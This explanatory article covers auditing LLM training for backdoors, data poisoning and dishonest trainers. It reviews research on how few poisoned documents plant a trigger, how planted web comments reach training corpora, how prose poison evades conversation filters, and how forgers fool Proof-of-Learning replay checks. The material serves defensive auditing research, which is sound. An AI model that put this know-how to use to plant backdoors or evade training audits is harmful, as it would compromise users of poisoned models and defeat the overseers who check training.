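# Detecting backdoors and undeclared changes while a large language model is being trained

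## What is an auditor looking for while a model trains?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights as a programmer would read code, so someone with influence over the training can leave a harmful behaviour in the model that later users will not notice. Auditing during training means trying to catch such behaviour before the run ends. The trainer is the person or organisation that runs the training and may be dishonest. The auditor checks the training and may work inside or outside that organisation.

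### One training step

Training repeats one operation many thousands of times. The trainer's program takes a batch of examples from the data, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. An optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into changes, moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest form, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, take as the basis for their audit method, one step is

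$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_t; d)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $d$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

A training step gives the same new weights whenever it starts from the same weights and uses the same batch and settings. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) builds on this property. Anyone who knows the starting weights, the training procedure and the examples used at each step can in principle compute the finished model. The recipe consists of the declared data and their order, the architecture, the optimizer, the other settings (hyperparameters) and the random seeds. In practice, the recomputed model only approximately matches the original, because hardware rounding differs slightly from run to run.

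A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. Berghoff's version also includes the number of steps taken so far, the indices of the examples used to reach the next checkpoint and, where needed, the state of the random-number generator. For many optimizers, a checkpoint also needs the optimizer's state. AdamW, which Seddik and colleagues used, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to calculate the next update. An auditor who restarts from the weights without this state will take a different step from the trainer's, even if the trainer was honest.

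In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 18,000 steps of about 490,000 tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The trainer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the recipe and the sequence of checkpoints. The auditor can see the 1,000 updates between neighbouring checkpoints only by replay, which means re-running the declared steps from the first checkpoint and comparing the result with the second.

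### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred extra examples into the data for a customer-service model, each pairing an ordinary request that contains the word "bluefinch" with a refusal. The finished model refuses any request containing "bluefinch" but otherwise helps users as normal. Seddik and colleagues call this targeted refusal. They also study the reverse, in which the attacker trains the model to comply with requests it should refuse.

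The attacker in this example used data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this in its taxonomy of attacks as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It calls an attack model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's parameters. Some poisoning just makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary performance measurements usually reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because those measurements don't include the trigger. Berghoff makes the same point about tests on the finished network, because there are so many possible inputs that testers are very unlikely to happen on the ones that matter.

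The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. It means little unless the tester measures it both with and without the trigger. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports fine-tuning four models on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned so that the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" would trigger toxic text. The models produced toxic text on 99.7 to 100 per cent of inputs with the trigger and 0.3 to 0.5 per cent without it. By contrast, in one of the heavily poisoned runs of Seddik and colleagues, three quarters of the batch carried the trigger and a refusal. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B then refused 88.6 per cent of requests with the trigger and 80.0 per cent without it. Users would quickly notice this attack because the model refuses most requests even without the trigger.

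### An outsider with bad data, an insider with a false report

The first adversary poisons the training data without touching the training run. Developers collect much of their data from the internet and from crowd workers, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that poisoning is in principle possible at every stage that uses such data: the initial training on bulk text, the later training on instructions, and the reinforcement learning from human ratings. The survey cites Carlini and colleagues, who showed that 60 dollars was enough to poison large vision models through edits to public web content. For language models, *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how a person known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories to plant a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The trainer here is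 honest and reports the recipe correctly, but does not know what is in the data.

The second adversary is the trainer, who reports one recipe and runs another. There are several ways to do this:

- Substitute data: declare a clean batch and train on a poisoned one.
- Add data: train on the declared examples and on others besides.
- Omit data: claim examples that the model never saw, or skip the training and submit a fabricated result.
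- Take undeclared steps: report one update and make four.
- Change the computation or its product: flip the sign of some gradients, or edit the weights directly.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training in scientific work, lists forbidden data, tampered gradients and skipped training as the main threats. Choi and colleagues add "gluing", in which the trainer joins the first checkpoints of one run to the last checkpoints of another to hide what happened early in the second. When *Foundational Challenges* appeared in 2024, direct editing of weights was still a hypothetical threat for language models, and researchers had shown it only on other kinds of network.

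How much an auditor can trust depends on how much of the training process the dishonest party controls. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes a malicious insider from a malicious developer. The insider works in a well-intentioned organisation and has to get past its code reviews, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests. In that case, the auditor may be a supervisor with an independent copy of the data. A malicious developer controls the whole pipeline, so an outside auditor works largely from evidence the developer supplies. *OVIG* (2026), a verification scheme for hired training services, assumes that the provider controls the hardware, the low-level code and the dataset, and knows the audit rules in advance. The scheme first requires a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the evidence before the provider learns which parts the auditor will inspect.

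### Checking the declaration and finding the harm

Replay works well against the false report, and the update equation shows why. Suppose the trainer declares batch $d$ and actually uses another batch, $\tilde d$. The auditor starts from the same weights and runs the step with $d$. For plain gradient descent, the distance between the two results is

$$\eta \, \lVert \nabla L(W_t; \tilde d) - \nabla L(W_t; d) \rVert$$

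and a poisoned batch, whose gradient pulls the weights somewhere else, makes this distance larger than rounding alone would. Now let an outsider have poisoned the declared batch itself. Then $\tilde d$ and $d$ are the same batch, the distance is zero, and the step passes however vile the contents. This inference from the equation agrees with Berghoff's own warning that his procedure guarantees only that the trainer used the data provided. Someone must still establish that those data are clean.

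An insider can also exploit the gap. A trainer who knows that the auditor replays steps has a reason to put the poison in the declared dataset and then follow the recipe exactly. According to *AI Integrity*, developers probably vet the smaller datasets for later training less strictly than bulk web text, and they may underestimate the threat from insiders at that stage.

A successful replay still greatly limits what an attacker can do. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) considers a trainer who can only choose how to round certain borderline values. The trainer can produce many slightly different models this way, but all of them come from the accepted data and settings, so the trainer cannot insert a backdoor of their choice. After a successful replay, the auditor can therefore focus on looking for backdoors in the declared data.

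In the other kind of check, the auditor searches for harm, inspecting the examples, the checkpoints or the model's behaviour for signs of a backdoor, whoever put it there. It is hard to know which signs count because, according to a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that NIST cites, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack. To a learning algorithm, "bluefinch means refuse" is a regularity like any other. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* shows how much the assumption matters. The original version of its checkpoint detector reached an AUROC of 0.232 on backdoored models, ranking clean and backdoored runs mostly the wrong way round. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When given example runs with backdoors as a reference, the detector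 reached 0.721.

| What happened | Replay of the declared steps | Search for signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider poisons data that an honest trainer declares | Passes | Can find it, in data or model, if the auditor looks for the right signs |
| Insider hides poison in the declared data | Passes | Same as above |
| Insider uses undeclared data or steps, or edits weights to plant a backdoor | Exposes it where the auditor replays the affected steps and the difference exceeds the tolerance | Can find it in the checkpoints or behaviour, but not in the declared data |
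| Insider skips part of the training to save money | Exposes it, under the same conditions | Finds nothing, since there is no backdoor |

The tolerance is the largest difference between the trainer's and the auditor's weights that still counts as honest. It matters because a backdoor may need only a small change. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol, which replays only selected segments, does not catch small additions of data and so cannot spot inserted backdoors. They say it also cannot detect small edits to the weights.

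Replay also requires a declaration to check. *SciCheck* points out that researchers often do not know the final architecture or settings until they have tried several, so it has them settle the dataset and goals first, then commit to a candidate procedure after exploring.

### What "early" means

An auditor can measure how early an alarm comes by the number of bad steps the model has already taken and by the share of the training compute remaining, which the trainer would otherwise have used on a compromised model.

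The number of bad steps taken before an alarm and the share of compute left to save can rank two detections differently. Choi and colleagues use an 18,000-step schedule, and I assume here that every step uses the same compute. If tampering begins at the first step and the auditor notices it at the next saved checkpoint, the model has taken 1,000 bad steps, but 94 per cent of the compute remains. If tampering begins at step 17,500 and the auditor checks every step, the alarm comes after one bad step, but less than 3 per cent of the compute remains. When Seddik and colleagues claim early detection, they mean few bad steps, since their method is meant to raise the alarm at the step where the attack enters.

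Catching a backdoor after only a few bad training steps matters because backdoors are hard to remove once the model has learned them. *Foundational Challenges* cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training did little, in most cases, to remove a backdoor. An auditor who catches the first bad update can discard it and continue from the previous checkpoint. A backdoor may even be detectable before it works properly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) varied the number of backdoor training steps and found that its detection score crossed the threshold within the first few dozen, when the backdoor still activated on many inputs that lacked the trigger. The threshold was set at the top 5 per cent of benign scores, so about one benign score in twenty would also cross it.

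### False alarms and the cautious cheat

The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that a check flags as dishonest. Choi and colleagues limit it in their definition of a valid protocol, which must accept an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject a false one with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, with both $\delta$s far below one half. A wider tolerance lowers $\delta_1$ and raises $\delta_2$. A low $\delta_1$ matters more when an auditor checks often. Seddik and colleagues set their threshold at a quantile of the distances between honest runs. If that quantile were the 99th percentile, an auditor who checked all 18,000 steps of an honest run would expect 180 false alarms.

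A published false alarm rate may also not hold for models trained with a different recipe. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) first measured its detector's false alarm rate only on models trained with one recipe. It then tested two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and both scored above the alarm threshold, by 5 and 6 per cent. The paper now recommends a normalised version of the score.

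No practical check catches everything, so much of this work relies on an idea from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* describes an adversary who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, such as a company with a reputation to lose. It calls the minimum probability of catching an attempt the deterrence factor, $\varepsilon$. Choi and colleagues, and later Seddik and colleagues, apply the idea to trainers, whom they describe as lying only when detection seems unlikely. If a successful cheat brings a gain $G$ and being caught brings a loss $C$, cheating is profitable on average only while $(1-\varepsilon)G > \varepsilon C$. When the loss is nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough to remove the expected profit.

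The assumption suits a commercial training provider better than it suits a saboteur who values the backdoor more than the job. It hardly applies to an outsider who posts poisoned text anonymously and has nothing to lose when an audit finds it. Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol accuse a party only if that party cheated, which a statistical threshold on weights cannot guarantee. An insider whose one bad step is flagged alongside 180 false alarms can plausibly blame the hardware.

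## How little poison does a backdoor need, and when does it take hold?

A detector must be sensitive enough to catch the smallest attack that works. Researchers used to measure an attack's size as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, then turned them into chatbots with clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat a private prompt, and one, which needed no trigger, made it favour a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after the clean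 training. The gibberish attack needed the least poison and still worked at 0.001 per cent.

In a trillion-token corpus, 0.1 per cent is a billion tokens of poison, which is a lot for one attacker to write and place. If the necessary share were fixed, larger models would also be safer, because they are trained on more data. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their main comparison could not show whether success depended on the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents.

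### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

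Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

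The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how this amount compares for the smallest and largest models. The shares in the second row come from Souly and colleagues. The rows below are calculated from their figures, and the last one assumes the batch of about 490,000 tokens that Choi and colleagues used.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
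| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned documents needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Training steps per poisoned document | about 100 | about 2,100 |

An alarm set at 0.1 per cent would not go off for the larger model until the attacker had planted about 600 times as many documents as the attack needs. Even with the threshold lowered to the small model's 0.0035 per cent, the attacker could plant more than 5,000 documents in the larger model's training data without setting off the alarm.

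Even when a batch contains a poisoned document, that document makes up only about a third of one per cent of the batch's 490,000 tokens. In Seddik and colleagues' heavily poisoned run, the share was three quarters. A detector that catches poisoning at that level may well miss it at the lower one.

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

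$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the dataset size has less and less effect. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are calculated from the fit, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could describe the same data.

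### Getting planted text into the corpus

An outsider must first get the documents into the training data, and developers discard most of the web text they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text posted in a public comment section reaches the training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page passes the developer's filters.

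$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

For the first figure, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced comments in the archived pages with their own short questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through the extraction software and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of those.

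At those odds, an attacker needs roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues give. The 190,000 estimate counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who first looked for pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts, though the scan could not show which sites block automated posting.

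The gibberish attack is probably harder to carry out through comments than combining the two studies' figures suggests. The figure of 250 comes from documents full of random tokens, whereas the comments in the HALFLIFE test averaged 37.5 words of normal English. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims in favour of a brand or company. Poisoning through advertisements failed altogether, because the text that the crawler's software extracts does not include them.

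### Harmless tests and dangerous behaviour

The 250-document result concerns a harmless test behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and, in other experiments, a switch from English to German because both can be measured during pretraining. A model without safety training tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, so a backdoor for compliance would be hard to distinguish from the model's normal behaviour. They tested harmful compliance only in fine-tuning and did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

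Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data to plant a backdoor in agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. When triggered, the backdoor made the agents download and run a script from the attacker's server. The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine. With that trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent.

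The attack worked far better when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, than when they contained sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. At 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.7 per cent with prose and 3.2 per cent with conversations. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the stronger version of the attack.

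This dangerous behaviour took far more poison than the gibberish did. A rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried as few as 2,500 documents, with a string of rare characters as the trigger instead. The agent then issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the trigger and never without it, compared with 20 per cent in a similar run at the full rate. The 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times the poison scored lower, at 0.8 per cent. The result shows that a small dose can make a model occasionally carry out a dangerous backdoor behaviour, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a reliable dangerous backdoor in pretraining.

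Larger models are not more vulnerable to every attack. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. After pretraining, their 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured name 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, so the model kept about 14 per cent of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent.

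### When the backdoor takes hold

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor began to work at a similar stage for every model size, once the model had seen enough poisoned documents. Runs with 100 poisoned documents never produced a working backdoor, so a model trained on 250 at even intervals probably does not acquire it until at least 40 per cent of the way through the run. If that inference is right, an auditor who tests the model's behaviour may find nothing for much of the training, even though the poisoned documents are in the data from the start.

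A dishonest trainer can implant a backdoor much faster by controlling the order of the data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints with their optimizer states, and resumed training from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run. They used batches made up entirely of poison for the English-to-German backdoor. Four such batches were enough each time for a high attack success rate. Having seen more clean data did not protect the model, and an auditor may have only a few steps to stop the attack before it works.

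Concentrating the poison in fewer batches takes fewer training steps but more poisoned examples. Four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples contain more than 4,000. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the poisoned share of a batch between 10 and 50 per cent, and batches with a higher share required more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned batches, however much poison each batch contains.

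The learning rate matters too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the language-switching backdoor, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning had little effect if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero.

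Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but at an unpredictable speed. Souly and colleagues trained several poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The backdoors' success rates all started near 100 per cent and fell differently depending on how the poison had been mixed in. One rate fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. In the model poisoned at step 142,000, the backdoor weakened only slowly over the rest of the run. In fine-tuning, by contrast, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

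Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German on strings that resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon disappeared during clean training, while much of the response to the real trigger remained. Poisoning early may therefore weaken the backdoor, but it also makes the trigger more precise.

A test can also miss a backdoor because it comes too early in training. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the model rarely produced the malicious command after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would work. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and the success rate with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0 per cent. The poison had entered the weights during pretraining, but an auditor who tested the pretrained model could easily have missed it, even with the correct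 trigger.

### Whether ordinary performance gives a warning

Trainers watch the loss throughout a run, so it would be convenient if poison visibly worsened it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this side effect. They trained poisoned and clean models that matched in architecture, amount of data and training schedule, and compared their perplexity $P$ on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

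$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $C$ sets the overall size of the damage, and $a$ sets how quickly the damage shrinks as $\varepsilon$ falls. The law describes general damage to the model and does not predict whether a backdoor works. The experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

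The measured exponents were not whole numbers, although the simplest theory predicts $a = 2$. In that theory, a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. In a 774-million-parameter model, both $a$ and $C$ drifted during training, and both rose with model size in models compared at a standard training length.

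Their explanation starts from the fact that a run of length $T$ learns the steep directions of the loss first and leaves the flat ones unfinished. Suppose the unfinished clean learning shrinks as $T^{-\beta}$ and the influence of poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$, with $\beta$ (here an exponent) larger than $\gamma$. One part of the damage then behaves like $\varepsilon T^{\gamma-\beta}$ and falls with time, and another behaves like $\varepsilon^2 T^{2\gamma}$ and rises. The two are equal when $T$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Putting that value back into either term gives

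$$\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

which has an exponent below 2. Sensitivity to poison therefore depends on how far training has gone, and a value of $a$ measured at one checkpoint may not hold at another. Halder and colleagues prove their exact results only for a simplified regression model. To apply the argument to language models, they have to assume, among other things, that training stops near the point where the two terms balance.

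The damage is likely to be too small for an auditor to see. If $a$ were 1, going from 1 per cent poison to the 0.00016 per cent that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model would make the damage about 6,000 times smaller, and a larger exponent would shrink it further. That extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and Halder and colleagues doubt that the law holds for arbitrarily small shares. But direct measurements also suggest that the damage is unlikely to warn an auditor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models had about 600 times as large a share of poison in their data as the 13-billion-parameter model, yet they averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

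## Why not retrain the model and compare the results?

The most obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it. The auditor follows the declared recipe from the starting weights and compares the finished model with the trainer's. This doubles the compute needed for every audited model. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditor who worked this way would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. The auditor also can't compare the finished models until the second run ends, and by then the trainer has spent the whole budget on a model that may contain a backdoor.

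### An honest repeat gives a different model

Even an auditor who could afford full retraining would not get a clear answer from it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The two final sets of weights were almost as far apart (a ratio of 0.955) as those of two models trained independently, with different starting weights and batches.

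Small rounding differences in the hardware build up into this drift because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. When Jia and colleagues instead restarted from the trainer's saved weights at every step, the largest error was 0.001. They also tried software settings that force the computer to calculate in a fixed way. These settings reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On a larger classifier, they did not reduce the error.

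An auditor who compares only the finished models therefore needs a tolerance so wide that it would hide most tampering. Restarting from the trainer's own checkpoints solves this problem, because the rounding differences then build up over only one segment. An auditor could replay every segment this way, which takes as much compute as retraining the model, or replay only some.

### Proof-of-Learning, step by step

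Proof-of-Learning and the later Proof-of-Training-Data are easy to mistake for full retraining. In fact, an auditor who uses either method replays only selected segments.

Jia and colleagues did not design Proof-of-Learning to find backdoors. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and a company that sends training work to outside computers to be able to check that the work was done. The cheat they had in mind wants credit for training without paying for it. The method works as follows:

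1. The trainer draws the starting weights from a declared random distribution. A trainer who starts from an existing model must supply a proof for that model too.
2. During the run, the trainer records the settings, the examples in each batch and a cryptographic signature of those examples, and saves the weights every $k$ steps.
3. The trainer encrypts the record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it, so that nobody else can later claim it.
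4. The auditor tests whether the starting weights look random. In one experiment, about seven training steps were enough to make the weights fail this test.
5. For each epoch, which is one pass through the data, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the $Q$ largest moves.
6. The auditor replays the $k$ steps behind each of those moves and rejects the record if any result falls outside the tolerance.

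Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints usually leaves a jump. To set the tolerance, they used the normalised reproduction error, the measure behind the figures of 0.955 and 0.001:

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert = \frac{\max_t \, d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k})}{d_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$ is the auditor's replay of it, $d$ is a distance measure and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two independently trained models. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than $d_{\text{ref}}$. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error of an honest replay stayed well below 1, so a trainer who already saves that often needs no extra storage.

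### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued, with experiments but no proof, that forging a record for a stolen model would take at least as much work as training it. In the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forgeries that took much less work. They invented the intermediate checkpoints, then made small changes to the training examples until a replay from one invented checkpoint ended within the allowed tolerance of the next.

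Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that the other succeeded only if the forger could choose the spacing of the checkpoints, which the auditor decides. But they also found forgeries that took less computation and did not need this advantage. One placed the invented checkpoints so close together that any error between them fell inside the fixed tolerance, even when the auditor replayed every update. Another exploited the auditor's practice of replaying the largest moves. When the auditor replayed five per epoch, the forger computed five large moves honestly and invented the rest.

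A relative measure of error deals with the closely spaced checkpoints. Choi and colleagues, drawing on the work of Fang and colleagues, divide the replay error by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the trainer's checkpoints at the two ends of the segment, and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's result. The value is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. If the trainer reports an invented change to the weights and the replay leaves them unchanged, the value is 2, however small the invented change is. The formula has a drawback for detecting backdoors, because the further the weights move in a segment, the larger the absolute change that fits within the same relative tolerance. This drawback is inferred from the equation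 and is not a finding of the paper.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better understanding of how deep learning finds its solutions. They reduced the problem to three open questions:

- **How much noise is honest?** They proved that for each step there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts honest work at a chosen rate. Calculating it would require an accurate model of how hardware noise affects training at that step, and nobody has one.
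- **Which updates can stand for the rest?** Replaying a subset is as good as replaying everything only if any false update in the run guarantees a false one in the subset. Nobody knows how to choose such a subset, and the largest moves do not qualify.
- **Does knowing the final weights make forgery cheap?** Some simple models have a single best solution, which every run reaches. Neural networks have many, and independent runs end far apart. Nobody knows whether a person who already has one set of final weights could construct a valid path to it for less than the cost of training.

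When Fang and colleagues wrote, no one had turned the uncertainty about the last question into a practical attack. The attacks that worked exploited the tolerance and the choice of updates.

### Records made by the chips

A trainer who wants to hide a backdoor is a harder opponent than a thief with a stolen model. The trainer has the true record of the run and can alter it, and may be willing to spend more than the cost of training to avoid being caught. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out this problem in a plan for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a large language model.)

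In Shavit's plan, software built into AI chips copies the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and records a cryptographic hash of each copy. The trainer must produce a training transcript that leads to each snapshot. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can train on a hidden stock of chips. Each chip holds only part of a large model's weights, but that part depends on the entire history of the run. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so a run on 1,000 chips would produce about 100 a day.

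Shavit also suggests that the chips log a hash of the data and settings when training begins. The trainer would then have to commit to a transcript before knowing which weights the snapshots will contain, which makes it much harder to fake a matching one. The plan works only if an auditor can tell a true transcript from a false one, and Shavit leaves how to do this as an open problem. Full retraining would not solve it, partly because of its cost and noise, and partly because companies would not hand over their data and weights. Shavit proposes running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

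### A seed that depends on the data

Shavit worked with Choi and Duvenaud on a partial solution, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the trainer has to show which data produced a given model. The auditor must be able to reject both a transcript that could not have produced the checkpoints and a false dataset that really would lead to the same final weights. To rule out the false dataset, Choi and colleagues take away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. The trainer must calculate the random seed from the data:

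$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input changes. The $d$s are the training examples, and $\circ$ means joining strings end to end. The trainer picks the number $s_{\text{rand}}$, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. The seed $s$ determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and which examples the trainer holds out for validation.

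A forger who edits an example to steer a particular update needs to know the weights at that point in training. Under this scheme, the edit changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so the edit no longer produces the planned update. Choi and colleagues argue informally that such forgeries are hard, but they do not prove it.

The seed does nothing about poison already in the dataset, since a trainer can hash poisoned examples as easily as clean ones. But it does hinder the attack with four fully poisoned batches that Souly and colleagues tested, because a random order would scatter those examples across the run. The trainer could still try to gather poisoned examples within a segment, because the loss-based test of data order only shows which segment an example belonged to. If 1 per cent of a 1,000-step segment were poisoned, that would be enough for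 ten full batches. The auditor would have to replay the segment to notice the change. (This comparison is an inference from the two papers, and neither tested it.)

### What a model remembers of its latest data

Replay is too expensive for every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that the model had trained on the declared examples. They found one in the way a model briefly overfits to what it has just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, their memorisation score is the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on $d$:

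$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

$D_v$ is the held-out validation set. The score is high when the model predicts $d$ better than comparable text that it has never seen. The auditor then calculates how much the score rose over segment $i$:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}} = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

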